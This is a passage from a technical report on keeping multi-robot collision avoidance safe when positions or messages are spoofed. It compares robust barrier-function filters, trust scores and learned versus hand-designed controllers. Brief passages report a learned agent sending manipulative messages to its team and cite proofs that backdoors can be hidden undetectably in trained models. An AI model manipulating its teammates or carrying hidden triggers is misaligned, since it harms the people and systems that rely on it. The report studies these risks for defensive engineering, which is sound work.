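(*A* + α(*h*))/(*K*₁ + *K*₂) ≥ ε,

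which means that it has enough margin already.

The designer also has to know ε. Dean and colleagues developed their method for cameras whose images a learned program converts into positions. The designer can measure such a program's errors in advance by comparing its output with known positions, but cannot learn from this how far an attacker will shift a position.

### A filter that does not need the bound in advance

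Nanayakkara and colleagues propose a filter that a designer can build without knowing ε. Their extra margin depends on how strongly the command affects safety:

*A* + *B* · *u* + α(*h*) ≥ γ₁|*B*| + γ₂|*B*|².

The designer chooses two positive numbers, γ₁ and γ₂. If measurement errors are small, the filter guarantees that the vehicle stays within the original safe region. For larger errors, up to a second limit, it guarantees only that the vehicle stays within a somewhat larger region. The designer still needs to know the error to calculate which guarantee applies.

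If both settings are 0.2 in the example, the robot stops at a measured gap of 1.4 metres. The table compares the three filters.

| Filter | Measured gap when the robot stops (m) | True gap if the reading is correct (m) | True gap if the reading is 0.6 m too large (m) | True gap if it is 1.0 m too large (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Measurement-robust, ε = 0.6 m | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
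| Robust, γ₁ = γ₂ = 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Nanayakkara and colleagues tested their filter on a simulated robot that had to stay in a corridor 2 metres wide while its main controller tried to follow a path that swung outside. They chose errors that always made the robot appear closer to the middle of the corridor than it was. With an ordinary filter, an error setting of 0.1 was enough to make the robot leave the corridor, but with their filter and suitable values of γ₁ and γ₂, it stayed inside at 0.25.

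When both values were 2 and the error setting was only 0.1, the robot stayed near the middle and did little to follow its path. Very large values can even reduce the protection, because they make the command change sharply when the estimate changes slightly.

### Comparing the filters

Cosner and colleagues simulated a Segway driving towards a boundary at 1 metre per second, with a measured position 0.4 metres behind the true one. With the ordinary filter, the Segway crossed the boundary after 3 seconds, while the measurement-robust version kept it inside. They also ran the method on a real Segway that estimated its position with a stereo camera.

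*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, August 2026) makes a broader comparison, dividing earlier filters into two groups. Some evaluate the safety condition at the estimated state and add a margin, as the two methods above do. Others look for a single command that is safe for every state within the error bound. The second approach can make a robot hesitate in front of an obstacle, because some of the possible states call for a left turn and others for a right turn.

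Rober and colleagues combine the approaches. Their first filter, the DMR-CBF, uses the worst value of *A* + α(*h*) within the error bound but calculates the command's effect only at the estimated state. The program can then check whether the error could have changed that effect enough to make the command unsafe. If the error could not, the command is certified safe for every state within the bound.

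The second filter, the NMR-CBF, replaces the worst-case calculation with a neural network that outputs the extra margin. The network first learns to imitate the DMR-CBF. Training then continues on simulated runs, with penalties for unsafe states, unnecessary changes to commands and large margins. This filter has no formal guarantee.

The researchers simulated a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, flying past an obstacle with a radius of 25 centimetres. They ran each filter 1,000 times at each error setting. In their simpler test, with a vehicle moving in two dimensions, a setting of 0.30 means errors of up to 30 centimetres in each position coordinate and 15 centimetres per second in each velocity component.

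| Filter | Unsafe runs at 0.10 (%) | Unsafe runs at 0.30 (%) | Average time to goal at 0.30 (s) | Computing time per step (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 81.9 | 4.33 | 0.01 |
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 17.7 | 4.50 | 0.47 |
| Nanayakkara type, γ₁ = γ₂ = 0.2 | 0 | 15.5 | 4.51 | 0.51 |
| Nanayakkara type, γ₁ = γ₂ = 1.0 | 0 | 3.8 | 4.54 | 0.59 |
| Nanayakkara type, adaptive settings | 0 | 15.7 | 4.51 | 0.54 |
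| One command for all possible states | 0 | 0 | 4.68 | 45.28 |
| DMR-CBF | 0 | 0 | 4.58 | 2.27 |
| NMR-CBF | 0 | 0 | 4.56 | 0.57 |

The filter that sought one command for all possible states was also safe in every run, but 2% of its runs at the larger setting did not reach the goal in time. It took 80 times as long to compute as the NMR-CBF. The comparison did not include Dean and colleagues' original filter.

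Each run had a constant error, as steady spoofing would produce, but the researchers chose it at random from within the bound. Even 1,000 safe runs are therefore weak evidence of safety under an error chosen to do the most harm, especially for the NMR-CBF, which has no certificate.

Rober and colleagues also tested the NMR-CBF on a four-legged robot walking past two fixed obstacles. The robot underestimated the distance it had travelled by up to 18%, and the researchers added a sideways error of 15 centimetres. The robot avoided both obstacles in 7 of 10 trials with the ordinary filter and in all 10 with the NMR-CBF. If the two filters were equally safe, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the NMR-CBF about one time in ten.

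The researchers knew the sizes of both errors and set the filter's bound to cover them, including the drift as it grew. A robot facing an attacker would not know these sizes. The tests also used one robot and fixed obstacles, so they do not show how the filters perform when neighbours move and react.

The NMR-CBF is a learned protective filter that can be added to a hand-designed controller. In these tests, the controller only drove towards the goal. An engineer who chose a hand-designed planner to avoid the weaknesses of neural networks would reintroduce some of them by adding this filter.

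### Training the barrier function with the policy

Writing a barrier function by hand is difficult for large groups of robots with complicated motion. *GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) trains one neural network to act as the barrier function and another to act as the policy. This protection depends on how the controller was made, because the policy learns to avoid collisions during training and no filter corrects its commands afterwards.

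Both are graph neural networks, which can combine information from any number of neighbours. For each neighbour within a sensing radius, the inputs include its relative position and, for some types of robot, its relative velocity. A laser scanner supplies the positions of obstacles. The networks learn to give a neighbour less weight as it nears the edge of the sensing radius, so *h* does not jump when the neighbour leaves.

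A program creates training examples by running the current policy in simulation. It labels a state unsafe if there is a collision. For most types of robot, it labels a state safe if the next 32 steps have no collisions. The remaining states get no label, because a robot that has not yet collided may already be moving too fast to stop.

Training adjusts the first network so that *h* is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, and its rate of change stays at or above −α(*h*). At the same time, a central program uses the latest version of *h* to calculate the safe commands closest to those of a simple goal-seeking controller, and the policy learns to reproduce these commands. The central program needs information about all the robots, but the trained policy uses only information about each robot's surroundings.

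Zhang and colleagues trained the networks with eight robots and eight obstacles for about 3 hours on one desktop computer, then tested them with up to 1,024 robots. In simulations with 128 obstacles and relatively simple motion, more than 98% of robots reached their goals without a collision.

The researchers also tested hand-designed barrier functions that, much like ORCA, divide each correction equally between two robots. With a cautious setting, these were about as safe as GCBF+, but fewer robots reached their goals. With a bolder setting, the robots often reached the limits of their motors and collided more. Zhang and colleagues report that GCBF+ outperformed the best hand-designed version by up to 20% in groups of up to 256 robots with complex motion. As crowding increased, more GCBF+ robots became stuck because the goal-seeking controller could not resolve deadlocks.

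Zhang and colleagues prove that one barrier function, *h*, can guarantee safety for a group of any size. The proof requires *h* to satisfy the safety condition in every state and to be non-negative for every robot at the start. A trained network may not meet the first requirement, because training checks only a sample of states.

The proof also uses the true states of the robots and their neighbours. The sensing radius was 0.5 in all the simulations, so if a false report placed a neighbour 0.6 away when it was really 0.2 away, the networks would leave that neighbour out. The proof does not cover this case, so it gives no protection against spoofed positions.

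Finally, the rate at which one robot's *h* changes depends on its neighbours' commands. A robot does not receive those commands during operation, so the guarantee relies on every neighbour following the same trained policy. A hijacked neighbour could break the condition even if all the observations were correct.

### Comparing a report with another sensor

A second source of information can expose a false position even if nobody has guessed the size of the error in advance. Suppose a neighbour's broadcast implies a gap of 1.6 metres, but a laser scanner measures 1.0 metre. A filter that always used the smaller value would stop the robot in time. The same filter would work with a learned or a hand-designed controller.

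Using the smaller value also lets a false report stop the robot by making a distant neighbour seem close, even if the laser shows empty space. The designer could instead ignore reports that the laser contradicts, but the robot would then miss genuine warnings about neighbours hidden behind walls. The better choice depends on whether the robot can stop safely, as a warehouse robot usually can and a fixed-wing drone cannot.

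The two sources also have to fail independently. Two satellite receivers on the same drone would probably accept the same counterfeit signal. A laser scanner and a satellite receiver rely on different physical signals, so misleading both would take two separate attacks. Measured distances between drones can expose one false position in a formation, but not an equal shift in every drone's reported position.

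### Accumulating evidence from radio signals

A radio signal's strength and direction of arrival depend partly on where the transmitter is, because the signal reaches the receiver both directly and by reflection. A robot can compare these properties with what it would expect from the claimed sender. A single reading is often unreliable, but combining many can make the comparison more reliable.

Ballotta, Vékássy and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems*, describe a protocol that uses such readings. Each message comes with a score *a* between 0 and 1, where values above 0.5 suggest an honest sender. The receiving robot keeps a running total for each neighbour:

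total = Σ (*a* − 0.5).

It trusts the neighbour while the total is zero or more. If the average score differs from 0.5 by *E*, the probability of misjudging the neighbour after *n* messages is at most

exp(−2*E*²*n*).

In their simulation, Ballotta and colleagues drew the scores from assumed distributions instead of measuring real signals. The average score was 0.60 for honest vehicles and about 0.43 for malicious ones. Under these distributions, a judgment based on a single message would be wrong 35% of the time for an honest vehicle and 41% of the time for a malicious one.

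A robot needs about 150 messages from an honest neighbour, or 294 from a malicious one, to bring the upper bound on the error probability below 5%. This bound is cautious, and a normal approximation suggests that about 19 and 47 messages, respectively, would be enough. Both calculations assume independent scores. If one wall distorted every signal in the same way, further messages would add little information.

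The protocol makes each robot rely mainly on its own starting value while the evidence is weak. Let *x*₀ be that value and *m* the average of the current values of the robot itself and its trusted neighbours. The robot's next value is

λ*x*₀ + (1 − λ)*m*,

where λ shrinks over time. If a vehicle started at 20 metres per second and *m* is 10, it chooses 19 metres per second when λ is 0.9 and 11 when λ is 0.1.

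The more slowly λ shrinks, the less early mistakes about neighbours may let malicious robots shift the agreed value, but the longer the group takes to agree. Ballotta and colleagues prove that the honest robots will eventually agree however many malicious robots there are, although not necessarily on the value they would have reached without them. The proof assumes that the scores are right on average and that the honest robots form a sufficiently connected network of their own.

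In the simulation, two platoons of five vehicles had to agree on a common speed while three malicious vehicles kept sending the same false value. Vehicles using the new protocol could start adjusting their speed immediately, whereas an earlier method made them collect scores for a fixed period first. When that period was a few steps too short to identify every vehicle correctly, the earlier method's final speed was much further from the correct one than the new protocol's.

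Agreeing on a speed can take many rounds of messages, but a robot on a collision course may have only a few seconds. At ten messages per second, 47 messages take 4.7 seconds, and the robots in the earlier head-on example collided after 4.5 seconds. Trust scores are therefore more useful between robots that have been exchanging messages for some time than between robots that have just started.

A check on the sender's identity also misses an honest robot that reports a wrong position, like the spoofed drones that Yao and colleagues simulated. To detect the error, the receiving robot would have to compare the claimed position with the direction the signal came from or the distance it travelled.

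### Invented robots

In a Sybil attack, one attacker pretends to be several participants. This gives the attacker more influence over any rule that treats all neighbours equally. If a robot averages its own value with those of four honest neighbours and one malicious one, the malicious neighbour has a sixth of the weight. If the attacker instead posed as five neighbours, it would have half.

Some protocols protect against false values by discarding the highest and lowest ones. Ballotta and colleagues point out that these methods need a dense communication network and an agreed limit on the number of malicious robots. Any such limit is hard to justify when an attacker can invent identities. A rule that discards one value at each end can handle one extreme value, but not three from the same attacker.

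Radio properties can help a robot detect invented identities because these properties depend on the transmitter and not on the name in the message. Messages sent under different names from one transmitter should have similar signals, which is evidence that the names don't belong to separate robots. This evidence is weaker when real robots travel close together or when the attacker uses several transmitters. Encryption that ties each identity to a registered robot would also limit invented identities.

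In collision avoidance, fake robots block space that real robots could use. With the 1.2-metre margin used earlier for ORCA, seven suitably placed fake robots could block every direction of travel. A learned policy that reads neighbours' positions could also stop or swerve in response, depending on its training.

### Wrongly excluded robots and late detection

A robot that ignores an honest neighbour during collision avoidance can crash into it, whereas a robot that does so while agreeing on a speed with others only loses some information.

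A safer response is to assume that the neighbour is still there but its position is uncertain. The controller could keep the neighbour's last reliable position and widen the margin around it over time. If the neighbour can move at 1 metre per second, the margin has to grow by 1 metre every second, so this helps only briefly unless another sensor finds the neighbour again. Fake robots would also keep taking up space until the controller had good evidence that they did not exist.

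A long record of honest messages can delay detection. If an attacker takes over an identity after 100 messages with the honest average score of 0.60, the running total is already about 10. At the malicious average of 0.43, it would take about 140 more messages to bring the total below zero, or 14 seconds at ten messages per second. Giving recent messages more weight would shorten the delay but would also exclude more honest robots by chance.

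These checks can run in front of any controller, but the controller must be able to act on their results. With ORCA or a hand-written barrier function, an engineer can enlarge the radius around a neighbour whose reported position is in doubt. A learned policy may have no input for that doubt. The policy on the LEARN drones, for example, always takes the positions of the two nearest neighbours, so removing one or replacing its position with a wide range could produce an input unlike any in its training. The designer could retrain the policy with uncertain and missing neighbours, or leave it unchanged and put the larger margin in a safety filter.

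## How does learning change the attack surface, and what would a fair comparison require?

Learning gives an attacker more opportunities before a robot starts moving, because they could tamper with the training data, the simulator or the stored network. Once the robot is moving, learned and hand-designed controllers share most of their weak points: the positioning system, the radio messages and the sensors. There are arguments for each kind of controller being more predictable, but they do not establish which is easier to mislead. An experiment could answer that for particular controllers, but only if it tested them under the same conditions.

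### What learning adds and removes

A system's attack surface is every point where someone could interfere with it. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a classification of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) distinguish attacks during training from attacks on a finished model. They note that AI systems are also exposed to ordinary cyberattacks on the computers that run them. The table applies this distinction to avoidance controllers. "Reasoning" marks conclusions drawn from how the controllers work, not from measurements.

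| Part of the system | Effect of learning | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Positioning | Shared | Separate simulations of each kind |
| Messages | Shared, but learned messages add a new channel | Simulation |
| Onboard sensors | Shared, though a network that reads raw scans removes the tracking program | Reasoning |
| Training data and simulator | Mostly added | Classification of attacks, and simulation without an attacker |
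| Stored model | Partly added, because hidden changes are harder to find | Theory for classifiers |
| Identical copies | Shared, though retraining can add variety | Reasoning by analogy |

A false satellite position reaches both ORCA and a neural network as a wrong number. Learned and hand-designed systems differ more in their messages when robots learn what to send one another. Each robot's network then turns its observations into a list of numbers that its neighbours' networks learn to use. Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, simulated such systems in coverage and path-planning tasks. A single self-interested agent learned to send manipulative messages and did significantly better than a cooperative team.

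A robot can check a neighbour's reported position against a measured distance, but a learned message may have no physical meaning to check. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends testing learned communication by removing, delaying, corrupting and restricting the messages.

During training, an attacker might control some of the data, the network's weights or the program's code. With reinforcement learning, the attacker might also target the simulator or the reward. In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025) show how much an accidental flaw in a simulator can matter. They trained a network to fly a simulated quadrotor along curved paths, tuned a hand-designed controller for the same task, and then tested both with realistic motors.

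The network's average reward was 2.9 out of a possible 15 when the training simulator left out the motors' behaviour and limits, and 13.1 when it included them. The hand-designed controller scored 12.7 and 12.6 in the same two comparisons. Ordinary testing would probably reveal such a large drop, but it might miss a deliberate change that affected only rare encounters.

Hand-designed controllers can also depend on simulators and models, as the 2018 flocking rule and the ACAS X table do. Tampering with those simulators or models could produce a bad controller even if it contains no neural network.

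A stored network could also contain a backdoor, hidden behaviour that only particular inputs trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor in a classifier so that nobody can detect it. For some training methods, this holds even if the inspector has the weights and the training data. The proofs concern classifiers, not avoidance policies, and the attacker must control at least part of the training process. An engineer can read ORCA's few equations, but doing so would not reveal whether someone had replaced the program on the robot.

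### Identical copies across a fleet

If a whole fleet uses one controller, an input that misleads one robot may mislead them all. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) reviews research on how shared models can produce correlated failures in automated decisions about people. A fleet of ORCA robots has the same weakness, since ORCA's guarantee requires every robot to follow the same rule.

Learning offers a way to add variety, because equally accurate models can disagree about individual cases. An engineer could train several networks from different random starting weights and install them on different robots. This variety makes a mass failure less likely but an isolated failure more likely. Suppose a false input makes each network fail in 10% of encounters, and 20 robots face the same encounter. If they share one network, there is a 10% chance that all 20 fail and a 90% chance that none does.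 If they have 20 networks that fail independently, the average number of failures is still two, but the chance of at least one failure rises to 88%.

Real networks would not fail independently if they all received the same false position. Using a variety of controllers could also mean using worse ones. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), which discusses areas such as hiring and lending, finds that several algorithms have an informational advantage over one, as long as the single algorithm is no better than any of the others.

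### Can small errors mislead networks more unpredictably?

One argument is that networks are more vulnerable because a small error can change their decisions unpredictably. There is good evidence that small errors can change a network's decision, especially when it has many inputs. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested image classifiers on the same kinds of pictures at different resolutions. As the pixel count rose, the classifiers failed with less distortion. Forcing a particular wrong answer took only slightly more distortion than forcing any wrong answer. The equivalent for a robot would be forcing a turn in a chosen direction.

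*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that, before training, the sensitivity of common networks grows with the square root of the number of inputs. By that formula, a network with 1,536 laser readings would be 16 times as sensitive as one with six inputs, if every input could be wrong by the same amount. Training changes the weights, so the ratio could differ for a trained policy. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do not determine whether the cause is the number of inputs, the data or the design of the networks.

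Small errors can also change the decisions of hand-designed rules, contrary to the argument's assumption. In the earlier head-on example, ORCA turns right if a report places the neighbour 1 millimetre to the left, and turns left if the report places it 1 millimetre to the right. Either turn is safe if the robot completes it, but repeatedly changing direction is dangerous.

*Hysteresis-Based RL* (De Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw, 2022) demonstrates this danger with a learned policy. The simulated vehicle moves forward at a fixed speed and chooses only how far to steer left or right around an obstacle. With measurement noise of 0.1 units, it passed safely when it started 0.15 units to either side of the centre line, but when it started on the line, the noise kept reversing its choice of side and it hit the obstacle.

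They propose adding hysteresis, which makes the vehicle keep its first choice until the measurements clearly favour the other side. ORCA has a partial equivalent, because it calculates each correction from the robot's current velocity. Once the robot has turned right, the smallest further correction is usually also to the right. Whether a controller keeps its last choice may therefore matter more here than whether it is learned.

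*Obstacle Avoidance via Hybrid Feedback* (Berkane, Bisoffi and Dimarogonas, 2021) describes a related limit on any avoidance rule whose command varies smoothly with position. From some starting points, deliberately chosen disturbances to the robot's motion, however small, can keep it from reaching its goal. These points may be so rare that a random start would almost never be one of them. The limit applies to smooth hand-designed rules, such as artificial potential fields, as well as to smooth networks.

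A network may be "unpredictable" in the sense that its designers can't anticipate its decisions by reading its weights. An attacker with a copy of the network can still use a computer to calculate its exact decision for any given input.

A changed decision does not always cause a collision. Everett and colleagues point out that some wrong actions are much worse than others. A robot in open space may have time to correct one bad turn, while one in a narrow gap may not. Small errors are therefore a good reason to test networks carefully, but they do not show that a hand-designed rule would do better with the same false position.

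### Are published rules easier to exploit?

Anyone can look up how ORCA and similar rules respond, which could make them more vulnerable than learned policies. The published equations help an attacker calculate the offset that prevents a turn, but the attacker would also need to know the robot's margin and both robots' positions.

The calculation is harder in a swarm, where each drone responds to several others. Yao and colleagues knew the flocking rule but still needed a search program to find failures efficiently. Their stronger search used simulated drones' responses to false positions. The same approach could also test a learned policy, since it requires a working copy of the controller, not a readable formula.

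The argument also relies on keeping the network secret. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends assuming instead that the attacker understands exactly how the defence works, which is known in cryptography as Kerckhoffs' principle. Someone who obtained one robot from a fleet might be able to copy its network. A program could then use the network's weights to calculate how each input affects the output, which can make harmful errors easier to find.

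Secrecy or complexity may slow an attacker without making the controller safer. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that a defence is not more robust just because finding a harmful input takes ten seconds instead of one. A delay might still matter during a short flight, but not if the attacker can prepare beforehand.

Predictability also helps designers, who can use the same geometry to choose ORCA's safety margin. Knowing the rule does not help an attacker if the spoofed errors stay within that margin and ORCA's other assumptions hold.

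### Giving both controllers the same task

This report did not search systematically for studies that attack both learned policies and hand-designed planners and compare the results, so such studies may exist even though none is discussed here. Comparisons without an attacker already show how unequal conditions can distort a result.

Kunapuli and colleagues found that earlier studies of quadrotors had often given learned controllers an advantage. Researchers trained the networks to maximize the test score but tuned the hand-designed controllers manually. They often trained the networks on the test task but tuned the other controllers for hovering. Some also gave only the networks information about the path ahead.

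To correct this, Kunapuli and colleagues automatically tuned the hand-designed controller's eight settings using the networks' reward. Both controllers trained on the same kinds of path and received the next 10 points along it. Over 1,000 runs, the average rewards were 14.2 for the learned controller and 13.4 for the hand-designed one on a plain quadrotor, but 13.6 and 13.8, respectively, on a quadrotor with a fixed arm.

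The gap between the two controllers still depended on the task. With 0.79 seconds to catch a ball, the learned controller succeeded 65% of the time and the hand-designed one 30%. With 1.99 seconds, the rates were 99% and 97%. A comparison under spoofing would likewise need several kinds of encounter, from open space to crowded crossings.

### Equal information and equal errors

Both controllers should receive the same information about their neighbours. If ORCA relied on broadcasts and a learned policy on a laser scanner, whichever controller used the spoofed source could look more vulnerable. Testing each controller with both sources would separate the effect of learning from the effect of the source. ORCA would need a tracking program to use the laser, and the researchers would have to report that program's errors.

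The vehicles must also have the same size, top speed, braking and control rate. A rule designed for robots that can move sideways could fail on wheeled robots even without falsified inputs.

Equal error bounds are harder to define when policies take different inputs. A limit of 10 centimetres on each of two coordinates allows a total error of at most about 14 centimetres, measured as the Euclidean length of the combined change. The same limit on each of 1,536 laser readings allows 3.9 metres. Treating these limits as equal could make a sensor-level policy look fragile because its attacker had far more freedom to alter the input.

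To test false positions, researchers could shift the neighbour's apparent location by the same distance for both controllers and calculate how that shift would appear in each controller's input. The error should also last equally long for both, since a steady offset can do more harm than one that changes every second.

### Equal performance and margins before interference

A comparison can also mislead if the controllers fail at different rates before any spoofing. Suppose a learned policy fails in 1% of runs with true positions and 9% with false ones, while a planner fails in 10% and 15%. The learned policy's failure rate rises by 8 percentage points and the planner's by 5, so the learned policy looks more vulnerable even though it fails less often in both conditions. Tuning the controllers to fail equally often without spoofing could change either increase.

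The controllers must reach that rate at similar speeds, because a slower robot has more time to react. If no setting matches both rate and speed, researchers can test each controller at several speeds and safety margins, then compare the full range of results.

Safety margins alone can determine which policy performs better. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) compares policies for a simulated robot arm that must move past two pillars. Policies trained with an extra reward for staying away from the pillars kept several centimetres of clearance. Policies trained without it kept close to zero, and their performance fell markedly when the pillars were wider than in training. Both groups were learned, so the difference came from the clearance they had learned to keep.

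In the head-on example, where the combined radius is 1.0 metre, a learned policy might keep an extra 0.4 metres of clearance. If a false position reduces the true separation by 0.3 metres, the learned policy avoids a collision and ORCA without a margin does not. But if ORCA has a margin of 0.6 metres and the error is 0.5 metres, ORCA avoids a collision and the learned policy does not. Both outcomes depend on the size of the margins, so they are weak evidence about learning. A fair comparison would give the designers of both controllers the same error bound and the same opportunity to tune their margins for it.

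### Searching for failures in each controller

A search that works well on one controller may miss failures in another, as Yao and colleagues' weaker search did with the Olfati-Saber rule. A search that follows small changes in a network's output could likewise struggle with ORCA. When ORCA detects no conflict, a slightly different position usually leaves its command unchanged, so the search has no indication of which direction to try next.

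An attack search designed only for ORCA or only for learned networks could make the other type of controller look safer. Researchers should therefore run several searches on each controller, including one designed for it, and count every failure that any of them finds. Each controller should get the same number of simulated runs, and the searches should account for any defence.

Testing a single trained network is not enough either, because another network with the same average performance might fail in different encounters. Researchers could train several with different random seeds and report the results for each. They would also need enough test runs, since a difference between failure rates of 5% and 10% could easily arise by chance with 100 runs per controller but would be convincing with 1,000.

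### Counting failures and testing filters

The ranking can also depend on what counts as a failure. If one controller has 2 collisions and 30 deadlocks in 100 runs and another has 10 collisions and 5 deadlocks, the first looks better on collisions and the second on completed journeys. When a controller fails to settle on a maneuver, a robot that can stop may get stuck where a vehicle with a fixed forward speed would crash.

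Researchers need to count needless evasions separately, by repeating each run with true positions and comparing the two paths. Otherwise, a controller that swerved away from every reported position could look safest. This count is especially important in tests with invented neighbours.

Finally, both controllers should be tested with and without the same safety filter. Adding a filter to only one would make the comparison unfair, and testing only one arrangement could miss a change in which controller collides less. Suppose that, without a filter, the learned policy collides in 12 of 100 runs and the planner in 8. If 10 of the policy's collisions come from bad commands that the filter can detect despite the false positions, the filter could reduce the policy's total to 2. If the planner's collisions all come from false positions that also mislead the filter, the planner's total would stay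 at 8.

*Vision-based Goal-Reaching Control for Mobile Robots Using a Hierarchical Learning Framework* (2026) is a useful model for this test. It kept one trained table of action values, switched the hand-written rules that modify the table's commands on and off, and recorded how often those rules overrode the table. A similar record for a safety filter would show how much of each controller's success came from the filter.

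A shared filter may not remove indecision in front of an obstacle. Berkane and Bisoffi (2019), in *A Hybrid Controller for Obstacle Avoidance in an n-dimensional Euclidean Space*, note that the limit on smooth avoidance rules also applies to methods based on barrier functions. Researchers who add hysteresis to one controller should therefore also test it on the other.
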